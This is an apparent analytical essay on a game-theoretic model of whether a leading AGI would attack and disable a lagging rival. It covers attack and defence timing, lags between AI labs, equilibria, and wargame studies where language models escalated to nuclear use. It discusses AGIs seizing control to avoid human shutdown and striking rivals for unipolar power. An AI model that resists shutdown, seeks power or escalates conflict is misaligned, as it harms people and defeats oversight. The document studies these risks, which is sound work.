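Attacks have stages too, and a count of discovered flaws measures only the first. Epoch AI warns against confusing finding a flaw with being able to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6 found hundreds of flaws, but according to Intel 471 it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview is much better at both finding and exploiting flaws.

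Because search is only one stage of each task, speeding it up can change who wins. Suppose an attack takes 40 days, with 30 days of search and 10 of other work. A defence takes 20 days, with 10 days of search, which is shorter because the laggard knows its own systems, and 10 of repair. With a lag of 15 days, the laggard is ready 5 days before the attack. If search becomes ten times as fast for both, the attack takes 13 days and the defence 11, so the attack comes 13 days before the laggard is ready. If repair also becomes ten times as fast, the defence takes 2 days, but the attack still comes 4 days before the laggard is ready.

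Anthropic expects that attackers could benefit in the short term if developers release such models carelessly, and that defenders will benefit in the long term by fixing flaws before they release new code. This resembles the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But Anthropic's forecast is about software in general, where defenders can keep improving for years, whereas a laggard may have only a few weeks.

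### How far behind the second project might be

Gaps between today's leading models offer some evidence about the lag. Epoch AI combines many test results into an overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's report on Epoch's analysis, says that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

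Seven weeks is how long one model stays on top. The lag between companies can be longer, because a company's new model can overtake its own earlier one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1 follows o1-mini, and o3-pro follows o3. The lag can also be shorter, since a rival may match the leader some time before overtaking it.

Other estimates measure catching up more directly. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that an open model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed one from 3.4 months earlier.

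The estimated lag depends on the measure used. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. The two figures may differ because the best score rises in steps or because it rose unusually fast in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that open models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly.

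Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These comparisons between groups probably overstate the lag between the first two projects, because the closest competitor to a closed American model may be another closed American model.

Lags in past races varied widely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer readers to Bostrom's survey of such races in *Superintelligence*. The first American and Soviet atomic tests were four years apart, but the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did. These gaps are between public tests and launches, so they may differ from the gaps in underlying ability.

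Release dates have the same problem. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws before any public release, and a company could likewise use an AGI internally long before outsiders could test it. If every company waits equally long, release dates still give the right lag. But suppose the leader completes takeoff on 1 January and waits six months to release its AGI, while the second company completes takeoff on 1 April and releases immediately. Going by release dates, the second company appears to be three months ahead, although it completed takeoff three months after the leader.

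AGI also may not arrive through the steady progress that has produced these short gaps. GPT-4 led for a year after an unusually large advance, and a similar jump could give the first AGI a long lead. Spying could shorten that lead. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country that can steal the leader's model may never fall far behind, although it might lack the computing power to make full use of it.

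If the lag is seven weeks, any attack that takes less than 49 days succeeds, however quickly the laggard could defend itself after takeoff. With a lag of four months, the limit is about 120 days. The claim that LT > AT is plausible if an attack takes days, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples. But nobody has measured how long it would take to disable an AGI permanently. The leader might have to destroy every copy of its rival, including copies it does not know about, and the time taken to find flaws in a browser is a poor guide to how long that would take.

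### Physical attacks and nuclear forces

If an AGI's rival controls machines or has a state's protection, the leader might need physical force, and results about software may not apply. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that scaling up missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. Suppose each side has ten missiles, each defensive missile has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. The attacker can expect two hits. With a hundred missiles on each side, it can expect twenty. The defender can't fix this by launching many more missiles, since they would interfere with one another.

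Nuclear weapons could make a decisive attack very slow. Delaney doubts that a country with an early superintelligence could easily disarm a nuclear rival, because a state can isolate its command systems from outside networks. An attempt to disable the missiles physically would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads. If the laggard has this protection, a lead of a few months may be far too short. The protection would also exist before the laggard's takeoff, so the laggard's effective defence time could be zero or even negative.

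That argument is about states, and it helps an AGI only if a nuclear state treats an attack on the AGI as an attack on itself. A leader might quietly disable the laggard's software without giving the state a clear reason to respond.

### Giving defenders a head start

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose that human engineers find and repair flaws in an AGI's systems before the AGI has to defend itself, perhaps with AI that repairs software automatically. They describe this as reducing DT, the time the defence takes. The laggard then survives if the work saves more days than the leader's margin. If the attack takes 40 days, the lag is 30 days and the defence takes 20 days, that margin is 10 days.

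Treating the head start only as a shorter DT understates its possible value. If the lag is 60 days instead, the laggard completes takeoff 20 days after the attack, so a defence that begins at takeoff is too late even if DT is zero. But engineers can start work before takeoff, and if they complete the defence before the attack arrives, the laggard survives even though LT > AT.

Making the defence good enough is difficult because engineers would be preparing for an attacker that may be more capable than any of their tools. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the leader needs only one, which takes a day to find. If search time is inversely proportional to the number of flaws left, repairing five raises it to two days and repairing nine raises it to ten. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, which are probably also the hardest.

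Project Glasswing was a real attempt at such a head start. Anthropic gave partners early access so they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, so a leading developer can choose to share defensive tools with competitors. But the programme found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Automatic repair would help only if organisations also installed the repairs promptly.

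Access to good defences is also uneven. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that large technology companies willingly spend heavily on the best defences, but that organisations using their products get only some of the benefit, and many of these organisations also run their own software. An AGI project at a large company might be well protected but still depend on suppliers that are not.

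The same tools can also help the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software flaws may help malicious users exploit them, and that the effect on the balance between attack and defence can be unpredictable. Suppose an attack takes 40 days, a defence takes 20, and the lag is 15, so the laggard finishes its defence 5 days before the attack would succeed. If a new tool cuts 5 days from the defence but 15 from the attack, the leader succeeds 5 days before the defence is ready. Repairing a laggard's systems in advance avoids some of this risk, because it doesn't require giving the leader a better search tool.

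Despite these limits, better automatic repair would also make it harder for an AGI to disempower people, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out. This benefit doesn't depend on the LAD model, so better repair would be worth having even if no second AGI ever appeared.

### Shortening the lag with more projects

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that more AGI projects could shorten the lag. Suppose, for illustration, that each project is equally likely to begin takeoff at any time within a 24-month period, independently of the others. With n projects, the average gap between the first and second takeoffs is 24 ÷ (n + 1) months. The gap averages eight months with two projects, four months with five, and two months with eleven.

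Each additional project shortens the lag by less, and a shorter lag doesn't help if defence takes longer than attack. If attacks take ten days and defences are almost instant, it takes about 72 projects to bring the average lag down to ten days. If attacks take six months, five projects are enough to bring the average lag well below that. The proposal is therefore most useful when attacks are slow and defences are quick. More projects could also change how the AGIs behave.

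Real projects are not independent. They share published research, suppliers and staff, so a single discovery can speed up several of them at once. New projects may also start far behind the leaders, adding competitors without shortening the gap between the first two.

In the calculation, adding projects also makes the first AGI take off sooner, after an average of two months with eleven projects instead of eight months with two. Engineers then have less time to repair systems in advance, so this proposal could weaken the defence head start. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves doubt that the measure would make people safer overall, because more projects would make it less likely that people decide not to build power-seeking AGIs, and harder to detect and disable dangerous ones.

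## If the AIs choose whether to attack and defend

In the simple model, the leader attacks as soon as it can, even if it expects to fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each AGI decide by comparing expected utilities. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The roles stay fixed for now, so the leader never defends and the laggard never attacks.

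### The two decisions

An attack now succeeds if the timing rule holds or if the laggard has not tried to defend itself. If s is the probability that the leader gives to success, it attacks when

s × u(victory) + (1 − s) × u(failed attack) > u(peace)

Here u stands for utility, and "peace" means that no attack takes place.

The laggard's decision depends on a, the probability that the leader attacks, and on q, the probability that a defence would be ready in time (AT > LT + DT). If the laggard defends, it survives unless an attack comes before the defence is ready. If it doesn't defend, any attack destroys it. Treating a and q as independent, which simplifies the draft's own formula, the laggard defends when

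(1 − a + aq) × u(successful defence) + a(1 − q) × u(destruction) > (1 − a) × u(peace) + a × u(destruction)

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leader will value victory far above peace, because victory removes a dangerous rival, and peace above a failed attack, which wastes resources and could bring sanctions or retaliation. They argue that the laggard will value peace and a successful defence about equally, and both far above destruction. Later in the draft, they rank all the outcomes together and put peace slightly above a successful defence and a failed attack, because those two leave the AGIs in a long hostile relationship.

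The calculations below use numbers that fit this ranking but don't come from the draft: 1 for victory, 0.6 for peace, 0.5 for a failed attack or a successful defence, and 0 for destruction. A laggard that defends gets 0.5 even if no attack comes, which is 0.1 less than it would have got from peace without defending.

### How confident the leader must be

Rearranging the leader's rule gives the lowest probability of success at which an attack is worthwhile:

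s > (peace − failure) ÷ (victory − failure)

With these numbers, the threshold is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The leader attacks even if it expects to fail almost four times out of five, because failure leaves it only 0.1 worse off than peace and success leaves it 0.4 better off.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give their example leader the beliefs from their earlier ranking of the three durations, so it puts its chance of victory at 0.92 or more. Attacking is then worth at least 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96, compared with 0.6 for peace.

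If a failed attack is worth 0, the same as destruction, the threshold rises to 0.6. It can go higher only if failure is worse than destruction. To deter a leader that is 92 per cent sure of victory, a failed attack would have to be worth less than −4, which is far worse for the leader than being destroyed. If a failed attack is no worse than peace, the threshold is zero and the leader attacks if it sees any chance of winning.

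One of the draft's proposals is to give each AGI less information about its opponent's capabilities, to lower the leader's confidence. With a threshold of 0.2, this would prevent an attack only if the leader came to think it would very probably fail. The proposal can also make an attack more likely. In the draft's second example with normal distributions, much vaguer estimates raised the leader's chance of beating a defending laggard from 0.003 to 0.29, so the leader would attack with the vague estimates but not with the precise ones.

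### Whether the laggard always defends

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that one should almost always expect attackers to attack and defenders to defend, unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty. They assume for simplicity that a successful defence is worth as much to the defender as peace. Defending therefore never leaves the laggard worse off, so it defends whenever there is some chance that an attack will come and that the defence will be in time.

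A defence probably does cost something, since the laggard could use the same computing power for its other goals. With a price of 0.1, the laggard's rule becomes

a > 1 ÷ (1 + 5q)

| Chance that a defence would be in time (q) | The laggard defends if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 |

A laggard that sees only a 10 per cent chance of an attack won't defend, even if it is certain the defence would work. This contradicts the draft's claim that the laggard's decision depends more on the chance of being in time than on the chance of an attack. That claim holds if defences are free.

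What a laggard gives up to defend itself matters much less when an attack is nearly certain. If it expects to be destroyed anyway, it has nothing to lose by defending, so it will try even if the defence has only a 1 per cent chance of being ready. So in the cases where Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that the leader will attack, they are also right that laggards will try to defend. The cases are harder when a good defence might discourage the leader from attacking, because the laggard may then decide that it doesn't need one.

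### When neither side has a stable choice

A commenter on the draft suggested looking for the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The commenter thought finding it might be trivial if the AGIs have perfect information. It is trivial if both AGIs know that the defence would be too late, because the leader attacks and wins whatever the laggard does.

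The choice is less simple if both AIs know that the defence would be in time. The table shows the leader's utility first and the laggard's second.

| | Laggard defends | Laggard does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| Leader attacks | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Leader does not attack | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |

None of the four combinations of choices is an equilibrium. If the laggard is sure to defend, the leader prefers peace. But if the leader is sure to stay peaceful, the laggard prefers not to spend resources on defence. The leader then wants to attack, which makes the laggard want to defend again.

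The game still has an equilibrium in which each AI chooses at random between its two options. The leader is indifferent between attacking and peace if the laggard defends with probability 0.8, because attacking is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as peace. The laggard is indifferent between defending and not defending if the leader attacks with probability 1/6, because not defending is then worth 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as defending. A unipolar outcome requires an attack on a laggard that hasn't defended, so its probability is 1/6 × 0.2, or about 0.03.

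The probabilities can describe either random choices by the AGIs or how unsure each AGI is about what the other will do. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A later section covers the case where one of them can see the other's choice first.

If the AGIs attacked and defended automatically, the probability of a unipolar outcome in this case would be zero, because the laggard would always defend in time. Letting them choose makes the laggard slightly less safe, because it sometimes doesn't defend, in the hope that the leader won't attack.

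The AGIs may also be unsure whether a defence would be in time. Suppose they agree that it would be in time with probability q. If q is below 0.8, the leader always attacks, because its chance of success is above 0.2 even if the laggard always defends. The laggard then always defends, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is 1 − q, as with automatic behaviour. If q is above 0.8, both sides randomise. The leader attacks with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 5q) and each attack succeeds with probability 0.2, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is 0.2 ÷ (1 + 5q).

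Letting the AIs choose therefore makes no difference over most of the range of q. It helps the laggard when a defence is likely but not certain to be in time. At q = 0.9, for example, it lowers the probability of a unipolar outcome from 0.10 to about 0.04, but it hurts the laggard when q is above about 0.97.

### Making failed attacks costlier

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose making a failed attack worse for the attacker so that leaders will be less willing to risk one. A leader whose attack failed might lose a valuable trading partner or face a long war with the surviving rival. They think trade is more likely if the AGIs differ enough for each to be better at producing some things. They also expect the proposal to remain useful if later models relax the remaining assumptions.

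Suppose a failed attack is worth 0 to the leader instead of 0.5, and everything else stays the same. If both AGIs know that the defence would be in time, the probability of a unipolar outcome rises from 0.03 to 0.10, although one might expect it to fall.

This happens because the laggard defends less often. The leader now needs a 0.6 chance of success before an attack is worthwhile, so the laggard only has to defend with probability 0.4 to make the leader indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The leader still attacks with probability 1/6, because that probability depends on the laggard's utilities, which haven't changed. Three times as many attacks succeed as before.

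A higher fine for travelling without a ticket can have a similar effect. If the railway responds by sending out fewer inspectors, passengers may dodge the fare as often as before, and more of them will get away with it.

The effect on the outcome depends on how likely a defence is to be in time:

| Chance that a defence would be in time | Unipolar, automatic behaviour | Unipolar, failure worth 0.5 | Unipolar, failure worth 0 |
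|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Below 0.4, the higher cost changes nothing, because the leader is confident enough to attack anyway. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it helps a great deal, because the leader often holds back when it would otherwise attack for certain. Above 0.8, the leader already held back most of the time, so the higher cost mainly makes the laggard defend less, and the proposal backfires.

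Someone who thought every value of q equally likely would still favour the proposal, because it lowers the average probability of a unipolar outcome from about 0.49 to 0.40. But in two of the draft's three examples, the leader's chance of beating a laggard that defends is at least 0.92, so the proposal has no effect. In the third, that chance is 0.003, so the proposal makes a unipolar outcome more likely. The proposal does help under the vaguer estimates that put the leader's chance at 0.29, where it reduces the probability of a unipolar outcome to about 0.13.

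The backfire occurs only if the laggard knows that failure has become worse for the leader and adjusts. If the laggard keeps defending with probability 0.8 when its defence would certainly be in time, the leader's chance of success stays at 0.2, below the new threshold of 0.6, so the leader never attacks. The backfire also disappears if defending has no downside for the laggard, since it then has no reason to defend less. The cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.8 also depend on the chosen utilities, but the laggard has the same reason to defend less whenever defending has a downside.

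The result also depends on why a failed attack would hurt the leader. Sanctions might hurt only the leader, but a long war would hurt the laggard too. Suppose both know that a defence would be in time, a failed attack is worth 0 to the leader, and fighting off an attack is worth only 0.25 to the laggard. Defending is now less attractive, so the leader must attack more often to keep the laggard indifferent between defending and not defending. The leader's probability of attacking rises to about 0.29, and the probability of a unipolar outcome rises to about 0.17. If trade benefits both AGIs, though, the leader might doubt a threat of sanctions, because the laggard would also lose by cutting off trade.

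Making defence less burdensome for the laggard avoids these problems. If defending lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.02 instead of 0.1 and would certainly be in time, the leader attacks with probability 1/30. If a failed attack is worth 0.5 to the leader, the probability of a unipolar outcome falls below 0.01. This is another reason to favour automatic repair of software flaws, as long as it makes defending less burdensome as well as faster.

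### Changing what the AGIs value

Another proposal is to make victory less attractive by giving AGIs bounded utility functions, which have an upper limit. An AGI that is already near its limit in peacetime has little to gain from victory.

An upper limit on an AGI's utility isn't enough by itself to stop it from attacking. An AGI that wants at most a third of the world's resources gains nothing from victory if peace gives it half. One that wants up to a thousand times the resources on Earth also has a bounded utility function, but victory may still be worth about twice as much to it as peace. All the utilities in the examples above have an upper limit of 1, and the leader often attacks.

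The attack threshold depends on what the leader would lose by failing compared with what it would gain by winning. If peace is worth 0.9 and a failed attack is worth 0.5, the leader would lose 0.4 by failing and gain only 0.1 by winning, so the threshold rises to 0.8. But a lower limit might also make the leader care less about the resources it wastes on a failed attack. If peace is worth 0.9 and a failed attack 0.875, both the loss and the gain are a quarter of their original size, and the threshold is still 0.2.

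Even then, bounded utilities could help by making the laggard care less about what it gives up to defend itself. If both AGIs value peace at 0.9 and a successful defence at 0.875, and both know that a defence would come in time, the leader attacks with probability 0.03 instead of 0.17, and the probability of a unipolar outcome falls below 0.01. Bounded utility is therefore a better proposal than costly failure when the laggard can defend itself.

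A limit on utility does less to prevent attacks motivated by fear than attacks motivated by gain. A leader that already has everything it wants may still attack because the laggard could later take it away.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers could also make AGIs discount the future heavily, so that the long-term benefits of victory count for little. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula that shows how strong this discounting might have to be. In that model, an AGI earns a constant reward at each time step, but humans may shut it down with probability p per step. It can remove this danger by paying a one-time cost to seize control. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, so a lower γ means a more impatient AGI. If the reward is 1 per step, then

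Value of seizing control = γ ÷ (1 − γ) − cost

Value of staying peaceful = 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

The same formulas can describe a leader whose rival has probability p of destroying it at each step. The last column of the table gives the most reward, measured in steps, that is worth giving up to attack.

| γ | p | Value of seizing control, before the cost | Value of staying peaceful | Attack if the cost is below |
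|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 19 | 16.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 9 | 9.2 | Never |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Impatience can therefore remove the reason to attack. The third AGI would not seize control even if doing so carried no other penalty, because it would lose the reward from the current step and cares too little about later safety. But an equally impatient AGI may still attack if the danger is near, as in the last row. Saklakov also assumes that seizing control always succeeds, so the model leaves out the risk of failure, which might deter a real leader.

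Heavy discounting would also make an AGI less useful. With γ at 0.9, a reward 30 steps away counts for only about 4 per cent of its full value. If each step is a day, the AGI would care very little about events a month away. Developers who want help with long projects would probably not accept this, especially if their competitors' AGIs were more patient.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be more feasible to change what AGIs believe and value than to change the lag, attack time or defence time directly. That seems doubtful unless developers can reliably choose an AGI's values, and developers who could might instead build AGIs that don't want to attack. The proposal is most useful if it is easier to make an AGI modest or impatient than to give it human values.

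### What language models do in simulated crises

No one can yet measure an AGI's utilities, but researchers have tested how readily current language models escalate conflicts. An early study by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models into simulated wargames. All five escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The models sometimes cited deterrence or the advantages of striking first as reasons for their actions.

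Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players chose a public signal and an action without seeing the other's current choice, much as in the LAD model. But they could see earlier turns, whereas the LAD model has only one round. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a player's action didn't have to match its signal.

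Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats, signals or strikes. If AGIs behaved similarly, making a failed attack worse for the attacker might deter them less than the expected-utility model predicts.

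The most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, where its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. The attack threshold may explain this. If holding back means certain defeat, peace is worth no more than a failed attack, so the threshold falls to zero. A leader that expects the laggard to overtake it soon may be in a similar position. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from other differences between the games.

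The rules of the simulation encouraged escalation. The player that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a player with enough territory won the game. The simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. These accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. The percentages are also imprecise because there were only 21 games.

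Models look more restrained when they answer separate questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked the models to choose one of five responses. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

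GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and it reached tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts games, while the benchmark's counts answers. A player that used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 27 per cent of games of average length. The rest of the difference may come from the rules, the opponent or the growing pressure over many turns. The benchmark's scenarios had no score and no opponent that responded.

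The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An expected-utility maximiser with fixed beliefs and values would normally give the same answer each time, unless it was indifferent between the options. Current models may therefore be poor stand-ins for the AGIs in the LAD model. The study didn't compare the models with human experts, so its results don't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

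An AI's choice may depend greatly on the goal it has been given. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, describes a wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

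League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation more than the models' dispositions do. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell the two explanations apart. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may have made it easier to find peaceful options. If objectives do matter more, the restraint in their first two versions gives little reason to expect restraint in the LAD model, where every AGI already has goals that it seeks power to achieve.

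## If the leader can defend and the laggard can attack

If only the leader can attack and only the laggard can defend, the laggard can at best survive, and the leader needs no protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each AGI choose between attacking, defending and pursuing its other goals. The laggard might now destroy the leader, so a leader that doesn't attack takes a risk.

### When the laggard's attack succeeds

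The laggard completes takeoff at LT + TT, so its earliest possible attack comes at LT + TT + AT. The leader can have a defence ready at TT + DT. Takeoff time cancels as before, and the laggard's attack beats a defending leader only if

AT + LT < DT

Here the attacker starts late, so the lag delays its attack. Suppose an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 30. Counting from the day the leader completes takeoff, the laggard can attack on day 40, ten days before the leader's defence is ready. If the lag is 45 days, the attack comes on day 55, five days after the defence is ready.

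The leader's attack succeeds under the same conditions as before. If the leader defends instead, it survives unless the laggard attacks before the defence is ready. If the leader pursues other goals, any attack by the laggard destroys it.

The laggard's options are similar, except that its attack can fail in two ways. The leader's defence may be ready, or the leader may attack first and destroy the laggard while it is still preparing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the leader always strikes first if both attack.

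### Why the authors expect little change

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that letting the leader defend and the laggard attack has little effect on the strategic situation. They think the leader is unlikely to defend, because even a failed attack is roughly as good for it as a successful defence. The possibility of an attack by the laggard also makes pursuing other goals less attractive to the leader. They think the laggard is unlikely to attack unless it is very confident that the leader won't, because the leader might destroy it first.

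The argument about the laggard is weaker than it looks, because the danger of being struck first matters only if the laggard could have saved itself by defending. If the leader attacks and no defence would be ready in time, the laggard is destroyed whatever it does, so it loses nothing by attacking.

Even then, the laggard doesn't need to be very confident. With the payoffs from the previous section (1 for victory, 0.6 for peace, 0.5 for a failed attack or a successful defence, and 0 for destruction), a timely defence is worth 0.5, and an attack is worth more if the leader is more than 50 per cent likely to be pursuing other goals.

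### Which attacks beat a defence

The leader's attack beats a defending laggard if the offence margin (DT − AT) is above −LT, and the laggard's attack beats a defending leader if the margin is above LT. The table gives an example of each possibility with a lag (LT) of 30 days, with days again counted from the day the leader completes takeoff.

| Offence margin | AT | DT | Leader's attack and laggard's defence | Laggard's attack and leader's defence | Attacks that beat a defence |
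|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 days | 10 | 50 | Days 10 and 80 | Days 40 and 50 | Both |
| Between −30 and 30 days | 40 | 20 | Days 40 and 50 | Days 70 and 20 | Only the leader's |
| Below −30 days | 60 | 20 | Days 60 and 50 | Days 90 and 20 | Neither |

In the top two rows, the leader's attack is certain to succeed. If the leader values victory above everything else, it attacks and wins, as it did when the roles were fixed, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that letting either side attack or defend changes little.

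In the bottom row, free roles do change the result. With fixed roles, the leader attacked with probability 1/6 and otherwise pursued other goals. A laggard that can attack such a leader wins five times out of six, which is worth 0.83, compared with 0.5 for defending. It would therefore attack, so the fixed-role equilibrium no longer holds.

In the new equilibrium, the leader attacks half the time and pursues other goals the other half. The laggard defends with probability 10/11 and attacks with probability 1/11. The laggard's two options are then each worth 0.5 to it, and the leader's are each worth about 0.55. One AGI destroys the other whenever the laggard attacks, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 0.03 under fixed roles. The survivor is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard.

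A multipolar outcome is still very likely, but the leader attacks three times as often as before, partly because holding back is no longer safe.

The claim that the leader won't defend also depends on the payoffs. If defending lowers an AGI's payoff by only 0.02 instead of 0.1, a successful defence is worth 0.58 and a failed attack is still worth 0.5. When both defences would be in time, the leader now defends with probability 0.77 and attacks with probability 0.03. The probability of a unipolar outcome falls to about 0.01. Defences that barely lower an AGI's payoff are therefore still a good way to prevent a unipolar outcome when either AGI can attack or defend, because they protect both.

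### Why a peaceful leader might strike

If the offence margin exceeds the lag, defending does not protect anyone. This can push a leader to attack even if it strongly prefers peace.

Suppose the leader dislikes destroying its rival so much that it values victory at only 0.4, less than peace (0.6) or a successful defence (0.5). If it can defend in time, it has no reason to strike, because defending guarantees it 0.5. Otherwise, it can either attack for a certain 0.4 or pursue its other goals and hope that the laggard leaves it alone. If the laggard attacks with probability b, hoping for peace is worth 0.6 × (1 − b), so the leader prefers to strike when b is above 1/3.

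A typical laggard in the model values victory above peace, and its attack on a leader that held back would certainly succeed. It would therefore attack, and the leader would be right to fear it. If the laggard is also peaceful, and the leader knows this, neither attacks. Giving only the first AGI peaceful values may not be enough, because that AGI also needs evidence about the second one's values.

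The leader has some time to gather that evidence, because it still strikes first if it starts preparing its attack before the laggard completes takeoff. In the top row of the table, it can wait up to 30 days before deciding.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples suggest that this situation is unlikely. It requires defence to take longer than attack and the lag combined, so defence must be the longest of the three durations. In their example with six possible orders, the probability that defence is longest is only 0.02. But they expect a lag of months in that example, and a shorter lag makes the situation more plausible.

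Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 20. With a lag of 30 days, a peaceful leader can protect itself by defending. With a lag of 5 days, the laggard can complete an attack on day 15, before the leader's defence is ready on day 20. Adding AGI projects to shorten the lag could therefore leave a peaceful leader able to protect itself only by attacking.

### When the laggard can strike first

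The leader is guaranteed to strike first only if the two AGIs need the same time for an attack, or close enough to it. If takeoff times are equal and AT1 and AT2 are the attack times of the leader and the laggard, the leader strikes first if

AT1 < LT + AT2

Suppose the lag is 15 days, and the leader needs 40 days for an attack but the laggard needs only 20, perhaps because it has more computing power. The laggard can then attack on day 35, five days before the leader, so it wins if both attack.

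Small differences are enough to let the laggard strike first if the lag is short. In the earlier example of an alignment tax, with a takeoff of 100 days and an attack time of 40 days, the slower aligned leader can attack on day 154. An unaligned laggard with a lag of 30 days can't attack until day 170, but with a lag of 10 days it can attack on day 150, before the leader.

Equal average attack times don't guarantee that the leader strikes first either. If the two attack times are independent and normally distributed around the same mean, each with a standard deviation of 10 days, a laggard 15 days behind would strike first about 14 per cent of the time.

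Even a peaceful laggard might attack out of fear if it has a chance of striking first, which gives the leader more reason to fear it. This motive disappears if the leader always strikes first, because attacking can't save the laggard.

### A model in which both sides can attack

Scholars of international relations have studied this kind of mutual fear between states. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two identical states that each choose whether to attack. Neither has a head start. If only one attacks, its chance of winning is

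m × attacker's arms ÷ (m × attacker's arms + defender's arms)

The number m measures the advantage of offence. With equal arms, an attacker wins three quarters of the time if m is 3, half the time if m is 1 and a quarter of the time if m is 1/3. If both states attack, one of them gets the attacker's advantage at random, so with equal arms each is equally likely to win.

What the states do depends on m and on whether attacking a peaceful rival is worth more than peace:

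| | Attacking a peaceful rival is worth more than peace | Peace is worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage | Both attack | Both attack, or both stay at peace |
| Defence has the advantage | One attacks and the other defends | Both stay at peace |

The top right cell is a security dilemma, in which states that prefer peace may still go to war. Suppose peace is worth 0.6, victory after the costs of war is worth 0.7, and defeat is worth 0. Suppose also that m is 3 and the two states are equally armed. Attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is less than peace, so neither state wants to start a war. But a state that expects an attack gets 0.35 by attacking too and only 0.175 by waiting. So either peace or war can be an equilibrium, depending on what each side expects.

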